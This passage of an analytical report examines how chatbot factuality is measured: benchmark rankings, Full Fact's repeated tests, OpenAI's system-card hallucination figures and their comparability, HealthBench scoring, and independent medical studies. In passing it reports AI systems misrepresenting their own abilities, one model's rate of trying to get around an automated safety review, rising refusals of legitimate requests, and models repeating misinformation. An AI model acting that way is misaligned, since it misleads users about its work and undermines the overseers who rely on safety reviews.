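| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% (10th) | 73.2% (6th) | 62.1% (5th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% (9th) | 60.0% (15th) | 69.9% (2nd) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at keeping its answers to a supplied document but one of the worst at answering by search. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth both at answering from memory and at answering by search, but nearly last at keeping to a document. A single factuality score would not show these differences, and the best model for a lawyer summarising a contract may not be the best for someone looking up a tax rate.

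The gap between a model's Parametric and Search scores doesn't measure how much search helps it, because the two parts use different questions. The choice of questions also affects the ranking. The Search part excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and that model came last. Some of the human-written questions were included only if an earlier Gemini model got them wrong even when it searched. Choosing questions that older Gemini models got wrong probably makes the improvement to Gemini 3 Pro look larger than it was.

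Abstention also affects the ranking, because these scores count correct answers, not false ones. In the Search part, the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, declined to answer 4.4% of questions and got 11.8% wrong. Opus 4.5, which ranks sixth by accuracy, declined 16.9% and got 9.9% wrong. The effect is stronger in the Parametric part, where GPT-5 mini declined two-thirds of the questions. It answered only 16% correctly but got about 16% wrong, compared with 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

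### Answers that change from day to day

A chatbot that searches the web can answer differently when its search results change, but all these tests treat a model's accuracy as fixed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers 22 of these questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

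Many answers were accurate, and the recurring problems were ones that can arise in retrieval. Chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In what Full Fact calls "a handful of cases", a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Full Fact does not explain the inconsistencies in its summary of these findings. There are at least three possible causes: the model may vary its answers by chance, as most chat models do; the search may have returned different pages; or the company may have updated the model or its search tool overnight without announcing it. A tester could distinguish between the first two by asking each question several times on the same day and recording the pages the chatbot cited. The problem is in retrieval if the wrong answers all cite one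 outdated page, and in how the model reads the page if right and wrong answers cite the same one.

Publishing accurate information doesn't always stop models from giving wrong answers. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated the misinformation before and after the charity published its corrections.

An average error rate doesn't show whether a chatbot repeats the same mistakes. A chatbot that always gets the same three of 22 questions wrong has an error rate of about 14%, and so does one that gets each question wrong one day in seven. Asking again the next day would usually correct the second chatbot's mistake but never the first's. A company that runs its test only once can't tell the two apart.

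## What OpenAI's internal results show and leave out

OpenAI published internal factuality test results alongside at least six model releases between May and November 2026. The next table gives the main comparisons. All percentages are relative reductions.

| New model | Compared with | Prompt set | What OpenAI counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | False claims | 52.5% |
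| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | False claims | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Responses with an error | About 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Factuality-heavy; user-flagged | Not specified | Roughly 30% on each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Responses with an error | About 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Not specified | Roughly 60% on each |
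| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Responses with an error | "Substantially fewer" errors |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Mistakes | About half |
| GPT-6.2 Sol for ChatGPT (November) | GPT-6 Sol | User-flagged | Not specified | Large, but no figure |
| GPT-6.2 Sol for ChatGPT (November) | GPT-6 Sol | High-stakes; other factual prompts | Not specified | No clear change |

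The May percentages come from OpenAI's launch announcement. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI writes only that the model improved significantly on all three sets, particularly the high-stakes one.

OpenAI published two versions of its August results. The 62% and 68% in the announcement are reductions in the share of faulty responses. In the system card, OpenAI rounds the reductions to "over 60%" for Luna on high-stakes prompts and "roughly 60%" for Sol on all three sets. OpenAI measured both false claims and faulty responses but doesn't specify which the rounded figures describe. Sol's 68% and "roughly 60%" are compatible if Sol improved less on the other two sets, or if its share of false claims fell less than its share of faulty responses.

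The announcement gives results only for the high-stakes prompts, although OpenAI calls the factuality-heavy set its primary one. Sol's error reduction was similar on both sets, but Luna's was only about half as large on the primary set as on the high-stakes prompts. A Free or Go user who read only the announcement would have expected a bigger improvement on ordinary factual questions than OpenAI measured.

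OpenAI gives the absolute rates only in charts in both the May and August cards. It does print every HealthBench score to one decimal place, along with the average answer length.

### The high-stakes results disappear and return

OpenAI's September and October cards for the GPT-6 models left out the high-stakes prompts, and the launch posts don't appear to include them either. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has no figure for medical, legal or financial prompts. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) has a section on factuality, but the summary in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* mentions only flagged conversations, on which Luna at higher effort settings matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost.

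OpenAI may report more about factual errors when it releases a model for everyday chat. The May and August cards, which used all three sets, were for such models. The July card for the original GPT-5.6 family, which also powers OpenAI's coding and work products, already had a subsection on user-flagged cases.

The Astra launch post includes an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, figures that changed twice around the launch. The benchmark probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, rather than factual errors in the sense used here. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and elsewhere in the post describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims. It also says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which is close to the ratio of 2.9 between the two scores. A model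 would fail such a test by claiming to have set a reminder when it has no tool for doing so. We can therefore learn little from the result about the model's answers on tax or medicine.

OpenAI resumed reporting high-stakes results in November, with the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2 Sol. Schock (2026) summarises OpenAI's card in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, an AI-assisted article on a German technology site. The new model hallucinated far less often than GPT-6 Sol on prompts where users had reported errors, but its error rate was comparable on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts and on other factual questions.

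Given this split, progress on flagged conversations may not mean progress elsewhere. A test built from past failures can exaggerate an improvement, and OpenAI may also have fixed the specific weaknesses that users reported. Either would produce a large gain on the flagged set and little or none on the others. GPT-6 Sol's halving of mistakes in September was also on flagged conversations, so its gain on high-stakes prompts could have been much smaller, or zero.

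Models that OpenAI calls "comparable" may still have different error rates. In the August card, OpenAI uses "comparably" to mean that it found no statistically significant difference. If one model made errors on 8% of 300 prompts and another on 5%, the second model's error rate would be 38% lower, but the three-point difference would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, treating the results as independent. OpenAI could reasonably call those models comparable. Schock also reports that the new model refuses legitimate requests slightly more often, so part of the improvement on flagged prompts could come from answering fewer of them.

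### Why the reductions can't be multiplied

The high-stakes results can't be combined into one figure for the whole year, because the 52.5% reduction in May is for claims and the 68% reduction in August is for responses. Treating them as successive cuts to the same error rate would wrongly give a total reduction of 85% from GPT-5.3 Instant.

If GPT-5.3 Instant made ten claims per response, 4% of them false, and errors were independent, about 34% of its responses would contain at least one false claim. GPT-5.5 Instant gave longer answers, by 11% on HealthBench and 21% on HealthBench Professional, so it might make 12 claims per response. If 1.9% of those were false, the claim-level error rate would be 52.5% lower, but the share of responses with a false claim would fall only to about 21%, a reduction of 39%. If that share then fell by a further 68%, it would be about 20% of its original level,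 nearly a third more than the 15% obtained by combining the 52.5% and 68% reductions directly.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-5.5 Instant OpenAI used as the baseline in the August comparison, because it updated the model twice after launch. In the August card's tests of harmful content, OpenAI lists the launch version, the May update and the June update separately, and compares Sol with the June update. In the section on hallucinations, it writes only "GPT-5.5 Instant".

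OpenAI probably reused GPT-5.5 Instant's launch results for HealthBench in the August card, even though it states in a note there that comparison values come from the latest versions of older models. The model's four HealthBench scores are identical to those in the May card, and its average answer lengths match to the character. If OpenAI also reused the launch results for factual errors, the 68% reduction includes any improvement that users had already received in May and June. For example, if the launch version made errors in 25% of responses, the June version in 20% and the August Sol in 8%, the reduction would be 68% from launch but only 60% from June.

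In the section on harmful content, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" because policies, graders, datasets and other details change over time. The section on hallucinations does not include this warning.

The cards show how large these changes can be. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable responses to 70.3% of difficult prompts about gore and 82.7% of those about hate. In August, what appears to be the same launch version scored 60.4% and 100%. These differences are as large as many of the differences between models. In the Astra card, OpenAI reran some alignment tests after updating them slightly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of trying to get around an automated safety review rose from 5% to 7.3%.

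OpenAI describes the high-stakes set in the same words in May and August, but it could have changed the prompts or the grader in between. Such a change could make a figure that combines the two releases too high or too low. It matters less for comparisons within a release if OpenAI runs both models on the same prompts with the same grader.

The September results also aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In a footnote to the Astra post, OpenAI explains that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its API and its coding and work products, and that ordinary chat uses a slightly different version. The August reduction of 68% applies to the chat version. If the user-flagged test in the Astra card followed the same convention, the baseline for the September results was a model that most people chatting with Sol weren't using.

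### Better facts or shorter answers?

Some reported improvements could come partly from shorter answers. OpenAI doesn't publish answer lengths for its factuality tests, but the HealthBench results give a rough idea of how each new model's answers compare in length with its predecessor's.

| New model and predecessor | Reported reduction in errors | Answer length on HealthBench | Length-adjusted HealthBench score |
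|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5%, high-stakes claims | 11% longer | 49.6 → 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) and GPT-5.5 Instant | 68%, high-stakes responses | 21% shorter | 51.4 → 55.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol | About half, user-flagged | 45% shorter | 57.0 → 53.2 |

The May result is the hardest to explain by answer length, because GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer false claims while apparently writing longer answers. Shorter answers could explain some of Sol's improvement in August, but not most of it.

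Shorter responses could account for much more of the September improvement. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol made ten claims per response, 3% of them false, and GPT-6 Sol made 45% fewer claims with the same error rate per claim. If errors are independent, the share of responses with an error would fall from 26% to 15%, a reduction of about 41%, and the number of false claims would fall by 45%. Both reductions are close to the reported halving, even though the new model would be no more accurate per claim.

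OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Sol's shorter answers lowered its HealthBench score. They covered fewer of the details that earn points, and the length adjustment didn't make up for the loss. A patient might therefore have received fewer false statements but also less of the information they needed.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the improvement wasn't only a matter of length. Its HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's (1,760 characters compared with 1,764), but it made substantially fewer errors on user-flagged conversations. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol with methods similar to Astra's, so some of GPT-6 Sol's gain probably didn't come from length either. The average number of claims per response would help show how much, but OpenAI doesn't give it in the text of either card.

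### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI keeps most of the information needed to verify its high-stakes results private.

| Undisclosed information | What it would allow outsiders to check |
|---|---|
| The prompts | Whether they resemble real questions, and whether OpenAI chose them because older models had failed |
| The number of prompts in each field | How precise the results are, and whether law and finance improved as much as medicine |
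| The grader's instructions | Whether it treats unverifiable or disputed claims as errors |
| The grader's individual judgements | Whether it misses more errors in the new model's answers than in the old one's |
| The exact model versions and settings | Whether the improvement comes from the model, a longer thinking time or a different search tool |

The August version of Sol can answer immediately or reason for longer, and OpenAI doesn't state which setting it used to measure factual errors. It ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings and its assessments of dangerous capabilities at the highest. GPT-5.5 Instant was built to answer quickly, so if OpenAI let Sol reason for longer, part of the 68% reduction would not apply to users who leave Sol on its fastest setting.

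In September, these settings had the opposite effect. OpenAI found that the GPT-6 models' improvements on flagged conversations were particularly large at very low reasoning settings. A single percentage therefore can't describe the results for both users who want an instant answer and users who are willing to wait.

The test conditions can also differ from those in the product. For the Astra launch post, OpenAI ran the GPT models in its research environment or through its API. It notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because it has different instructions and tools. OpenAI also reported each model's highest score across effort settings.

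OpenAI could disclose much more without revealing any prompts. In the May card, OpenAI used McNemar's test to compare how two models handled harmful requests. This test uses only the prompts on which one model succeeds and the other fails. For example, if an old model made errors on 75 of 300 prompts and a new one on 24, and both made errors on 20 of the same prompts, then the old model alone failed on 55 and the new model alone on 4. If the models were equally good, such an uneven split would be extremely unlikely.

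If OpenAI published those four counts for medicine, law and finance, outsiders could calculate the absolute error rates, the reductions and their margins of error. The counts wouldn't show whether the grader was right. To check that, OpenAI could let independent doctors, lawyers and accountants mark a random sample of answers under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often they disagreed with the grader.

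### A mistake in a health test

Internal tests can unintentionally produce wrong results. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September to correct what it called a misconfiguration, noting the change at the top of the card. Astra's HealthBench Professional score rose from 63.4 in the launch post to 64.7 in the corrected card, increasing its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

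OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the correction, but it didn't explain in its note what was misconfigured or show the old scores beside the new ones. The correction made Astra look better, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to publish it. This case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do after finding an error that had made its model look too good.

HealthBench is public, so other researchers can run it and question a score that looks wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the high-stakes set. If its grader lost web access halfway through a run, for example, outsiders would find out only if OpenAI noticed and told them.

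### The case for internal tests

OpenAI can test its models on conversations that outside researchers never see. It reports that a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Some of their questions are vague, lack details or depend on earlier messages, and benchmark writers can easily leave such questions out. Users also tell the chatbot about their illnesses, debts and court cases, so publishing thousands of these conversations could expose people even with identifying details removed.

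Secrecy also keeps prompts and their answers out of training data. When a benchmark is public, a model may learn its answers from the web and score well without being better at new questions. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built another version from flaws found in the previous three months. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version, while Astra scored 100% and 39%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so memorisation may explain only part of the drop in scores.

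A developer can tune its models to its own test prompts even if it keeps them secret. OpenAI describes its factuality tests as a "sensitive research signal over time", which suggests that researchers use them repeatedly during development. Suppose they have five versions of a model that would each make errors on 10% of prompts in the long run, and they test each version on 300 prompts. By luck alone, the best of the five will typically have a measured error rate of about 8%. If the researchers release that version and publish its result, it will look like a 20% reduction in errors, even though the version is no more accurate than the others.

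A second set of prompts that nobody uses during development would guard against this. OpenAI takes a similar precaution in the Astra card's jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. It describes no such separation for the factual-error prompts.

Internal tests can also detect changes that public ones no longer can. On HealthBench Consensus, a version of HealthBench limited to criteria that physicians agree on, every model in the May, August and Astra cards scored between 94.6 and 96.2. OpenAI believes the main HealthBench test is also near the point where it can't distinguish the best models. A developer can replace easy prompts with harder ones whenever this happens, but each replacement makes older results less comparable.

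Internal testing also lets OpenAI check a model before release and hold it back if the error rate has risen. GPT-5.5 Instant came out on 5 May and OpenAI began replacing it on 6 August, so an outside team that needed four months to collect questions, hire experts and publish would have reported on a model that many users no longer had.

### Comparisons with Anthropic and Google

OpenAI measures its reductions in factual errors against its own older models, so they don't show whether ChatGPT is more accurate than Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A model that makes 68% fewer errors than its predecessor could still make more than its competitors. In the Astra launch post, the cells for Claude and Gemini on the internal hallucination benchmark are empty.

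Of the three fields, the post compares companies directly only in health. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 60.9, Claude Fable 5.1 58.1, Claude Opus 5 56.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1. Astra scored 63.4 before the correction. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5. OpenAI also changed some of these scores around the launch. Forlini reports that Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6 to 58.1 and Opus 5's from 54.5 to 56.4, which favoured a competitor.

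Google's FACTS benchmarks are more open and test several companies' models on the same questions. But FACTS scores measure how many answers are correct or grounded, not how many contain a false statement, so a Gemini score can't be compared with OpenAI's 62% or 68%.

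## Independent and public tests in medicine

Outside tests of chatbots' medical answers report failure rates from about 3% to over 50%. Much of this variation arises because testers define failure differently, often counting more than false statements.

### The study behind "a fifth highly problematic"

In *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Irish Times, June 2026), Houston reported that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, which Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April 2026. They had collected the answers in February 2025, 16 months before Houston's article.

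The team gave each chatbot 50 prompts, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (for Meta AI), Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The ChatGPT version is odd because OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini in July 2024. Either the team tested a model that most ChatGPT users no longer had, or the label is wrong.

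The prompts included "Does 5G cause cancer?", "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Jeukendrup, a co-author of the paper, defends the choice in *When AI gets health questions wrong*. He argues that fear, headlines and existing beliefs shape the questions people really ask, so a test with only neutral questions would miss much of the risk.

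Two experts on each topic rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The paper's abstract reports results by topic as z-scores, which measure how far a result departs from what chance would produce. Negative scores are better here, and chance alone rarely produces a score above 2 or below −2.

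| Topic | Mean z-score |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

The chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition, but z-scores don't show what share of the nutrition answers were bad.

The chatbots didn't differ significantly in overall quality, but Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. That conflicts with the abstract's z-score for Grok of 2.07, which corresponds to about 15 answers out of 50. The 29 probably includes answers rated somewhat problematic.

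"Problematic" is also a different standard from "false". Tiller's team used it for answers that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts considered completeness as well as accuracy, and looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. An answer on the carnivore diet could be problematic for this reason even if it accurately reported what supporters and critics believe. An answer that gets the year of a vaccine's approval wrong contains a factual error but is unlikely to harm anyone. The share of answers with at least one false statement could therefore be higher or lower than 49.6%.

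Other researchers have used the same word and found different rates. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of patients' requests for medical advice, in which the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%. The rosacea paper uses "hallucination rate" for the share of references that a chatbot made up, so its figures, which reach 58.3% for DeepSeek, do not measure false medical statements.

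Tiller and colleagues also checked references and found that the median reference list was only 40% complete and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate one. SourceCheckup, which checked whether cited pages supported medical statements, found a related problem in models released around the same time.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench is public, but OpenAI made it. OpenAI Forum's *Introducing HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries contributed to it. The physicians wrote a separate list of criteria, known as a rubric, for each of the 5,000 conversations. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation.

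The model being tested writes a reply to the user's last message. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 then checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is the total for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible total. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions.

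Suppose someone with a heavy cold asks how much paracetamol they can take. The rubric below is invented for this example. Answer A gives only the correct daily limit. Answer B covers everything in the rubric but also falsely claims that paracetamol shortens colds.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the daily limit of 4,000 mg | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol | +7 | No | Yes |
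| Asks about liver disease or low body weight | +5 | No | Yes |
| Gives a daily limit above 4,000 mg | −10 | No | No |
| Score | | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% |

Answer A has no factual errors but scores 40%, while answer B has one and gets full marks. A rubric can penalise false statements, as the last criterion does, but the people who write it can't anticipate every mistake. A higher HealthBench score is therefore good evidence that an answer is more useful, but weaker evidence that it has fewer errors.

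### The length adjustment

OpenAI has adjusted HealthBench scores for length since May 2026. It ran several of its own models at different levels of wordiness, estimated how much the extra text raised their scores, and now subtracts that amount:

Adjusted score = unadjusted score − penalty × (average characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

The penalty is 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Answers that average fewer than 2,000 characters gain points. For example, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had an unadjusted HealthBench score of 52.1. Its answers averaged 1,514 characters, 486 under the threshold, which added 2.9 points and raised its score to 55.0.

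| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 50.9 | 52.1 | +1.2 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 51.4 | 55.0 | +3.6 |
| Professional, unadjusted | 40.7 | 56.6 | +15.9 |
| Professional, adjusted | 38.4 | 54.0 | +15.6 |

Two-thirds of Sol's improvement on HealthBench therefore comes from the credit for shorter answers. The credit is reasonable if patients prefer a concise answer of equal quality, but the new answers earned only slightly more points on the physicians' criteria. On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment barely changes the gain. Because OpenAI estimated the penalties from its own models, they may be too large or too small for other companies' models.

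### HealthBench Professional

*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version for medical staff. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. OpenMFM's teaching slides on the paper, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), report that 190 physicians contributed and that the final 525 tasks were chosen from 15,079 candidates. GPT-5.4 grades the responses, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or harmful content.

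The team deliberately over-represented conversations that recent OpenAI models had handled badly, by a factor of about 3.5. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail. Like other prompt sets built from past failures, this one could exaggerate the progress of later OpenAI models and put the earlier ones at a disadvantage against competitors.

Physicians also took the test, each in their own specialty, with web access and no time limit. They scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The physicians lost points for leaving out anything the rubric required, so their score doesn't mean that more than half of what they wrote was false. Doctors also don't usually write chat-style answers,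 as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* points out about the original HealthBench.

A gain in the overall score can have little to do with medical facts. On questions about diagnosis and treatment, GPT-5.4 scored about 51 both on its own and in ChatGPT for Clinicians. On writing and documentation, such as clinical notes and messages to patients, it scored 34.6 on its own and 64.1 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. Writing tasks make up 27% of the test, so they account for about eight points of the 11-point difference between the two overall scores.

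OpenAI's system cards give these length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional:

| Model | Score | Reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | Low in ChatGPT |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 44.1 | Not specified for this test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 54.0 | Not specified for this test; users can choose |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | Probably each model's best setting, as in the launch post |

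Astra's score includes the correction of 22 September. The different settings matter because a model scores higher when it reasons for longer. OpenMFM reports that raising GPT-5.4 from low to extra-high effort added 5.6 to 7.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in OpenAI's comparison with Astra and 54.0 in the August card, although the comparison used a different version of Sol. Astra leads Sol by 4.2 points in the direct comparison, but by 10.7 if a reader subtracts the August card's figure from the one in Astra's card.

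### Factual errors marked by doctors

Studies in which clinicians read whole answers and mark false statements are more useful for measuring an error rate. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues used this method to test ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). A third of the questions described emergencies, a third described problems that needed a medical assessment within three days, and the rest were routine.

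Before collecting any answers, a panel of clinicians wrote down what each one should contain and which errors would count as major. Two respiratory physicians then graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a third settled some disagreements. These are the results for the first of two rounds.

| Share of answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
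| Major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Recommended care was not urgent enough | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| The same, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

At most four of ChatGPT's 18 unacceptable answers contained a major factual error. The others failed in different ways, such as missing a warning sign or recommending a routine appointment when someone needed an ambulance, so a fact check could pass many of them. The quality of the advice also sometimes changed when a question was asked again. ChatGPT's two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions, and Grok's for 84.7%.

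This test took place just before OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant, so it may be the closest thing to an independent error rate for the old model in the August comparison. However, Xiao and colleagues could verify only the model name shown on the website, so the model they tested may not be the same one. Their figure also excludes minor errors, and four errors in 150 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 7%. If Sol's 68% reduction applied to these questions, the four errors would become one or two, a change that a test of this size couldn't reliably detect.

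A smaller study from November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, used a broader definition of error. It looked for any inaccurate or misleading statement in 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Four of the 11 answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash and four of the 11 from Microsoft's Copilot contained such statements, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. No answer was potentially harmful. Gemini's rate of 36% is about seven times its rate of major errors on the respiratory questions, but the two studies differ in topic as well as in what they counted as an error. The results for ChatGPT and Perplexity are weak evidence of accuracy by themselves, because a chatbot that errs in 20% of answers would still give 11 error-free answers about one time in 12.

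Few clinician-graded studies compare successive models. *Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature*, published in July 2026, compared ChatGPT's answers with the views of specialists in children's hormones and growth. Reliability improved significantly after OpenAI updated the model, but was lower on topics that required more advanced knowledge. Over the same period, ChatGPT became much less likely to recommend seeing a professional, a change that a factual-error rate would not measure.

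In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher than those from older models and those written by other physicians. The post includes a rare figure from everyday use, a 71% fall over the two months to mid-June in the share of health responses that automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual problem. Because this figure comes from real traffic, it avoids the objection that hard prompts are unrepresentative. But OpenAI gives neither the absolute rate nor the monitors' accuracy, and it compared different conversations before and after, so changes in what people asked could have contributed to the fall.

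### Complete answers and accurate ones

In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) measured completeness and factual errors separately on the same answers. The 282 questions came from the helpline of an American pancreatic cancer charity, with identifying details removed. Cancer doctors in specialist training wrote the rubrics, which contain 3,130 criteria. To find factual errors, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro split each answer into claims and checked them with web search. A claim counted as false only if both models rejected it.

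OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of the 22 models, 82.3%, but it made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models. GPT-4o, an older model, tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro for the lowest error rate, with errors in 6.0% of its answers. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 53.8%. One of its answers called the chemotherapy drug Abraxane a targeted therapy, which is a different kind of cancer treatment.

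The low error rates are uncertain because the two graders sometimes make mistakes. In a manual check of 100 answers, they wrongly flagged 5.8% of those without errors and missed 3.2% of those with errors, which fits four false alarms among 69 correct answers and one miss among 31 faulty ones. Correcting for these mistakes lowers GPT-4o's error rate from 6.0% to about 0.2% but leaves Llama's almost unchanged at 53%. The false-alarm rate is itself imprecise because it is based on only 69 correct answers, so GPT-4o's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The test can therefore distinguish good models from bad ones but can't rank the best ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had an advantage, since a claim in its answers counted as false only if Gemini itself flagged it.

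Zhao, Damle and colleagues also switched web search on and off for the 40 questions whose rubrics asked for references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubric score fell from 66.8% without search to 63.9% with it, and GPT-5's fell from 73.8% to 72.8%, but neither change was statistically significant. The models searched on more than 80% of the questions, so failure to search doesn't explain the result. They may have built their answers around the pages they found and dropped correct material they would otherwise have included. The scores measure completeness, so they don't contradict the finding in *HalluHard* that search sharply reduced unsupported claims about medical guidelines.

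### Why exam results are a poor guide

Zhao, Damle and colleagues note that GPT-4 beat the pass mark of the American medical licensing exam by more than 20 points in 2023, and that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and others score over 92% on MedQA, a set of questions in the same style. Such scores can identify a weak model but are much less useful for predicting how often a strong one will make a false statement to a patient.

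An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of options, and the model only has to choose the right one. The grader doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can pick the right drug for a wrong reason. By contrast, one caller to the cancer helpline asked about screening after losing a father and a grandfather to pancreatic cancer. A full answer has to cover who qualifies, which genetic tests and scans doctors use, when to start and how often to repeat them, and a model could get any of these details wrong.

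The BMJ Open study offers some direct evidence that prompt format affects how often answers are problematic. Its closed prompts usually had one correct answer, as exam questions do, while its open prompts typically asked for a list. BMJ Group reports that the open prompts produced 40 highly problematic answers, which leaves nine for the closed prompts. If each format accounted for half the answers, the rates were 32% for open prompts and 7% for closed ones. The two kinds of prompt asked about different things, so format may not explain the whole gap.

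Exam writers also avoid false premises, which patients' questions often contain. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 addressed a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. One kind of answer warned against a dangerous change of diet and then explained what to monitor while following it. The physicians also found that when a patient asked about a specific disease, such as lymphoma, models tended to discuss it without first asking about other symptoms, which an exam question would normally list.

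## Independent tests in law

A lawyer needs a correct statement of the law and an authority that supports it, usually a statute or an earlier court decision. Testers therefore check a model's legal answers for false statements about sources as well as about the law, and the error rate depends heavily on which of these they count.

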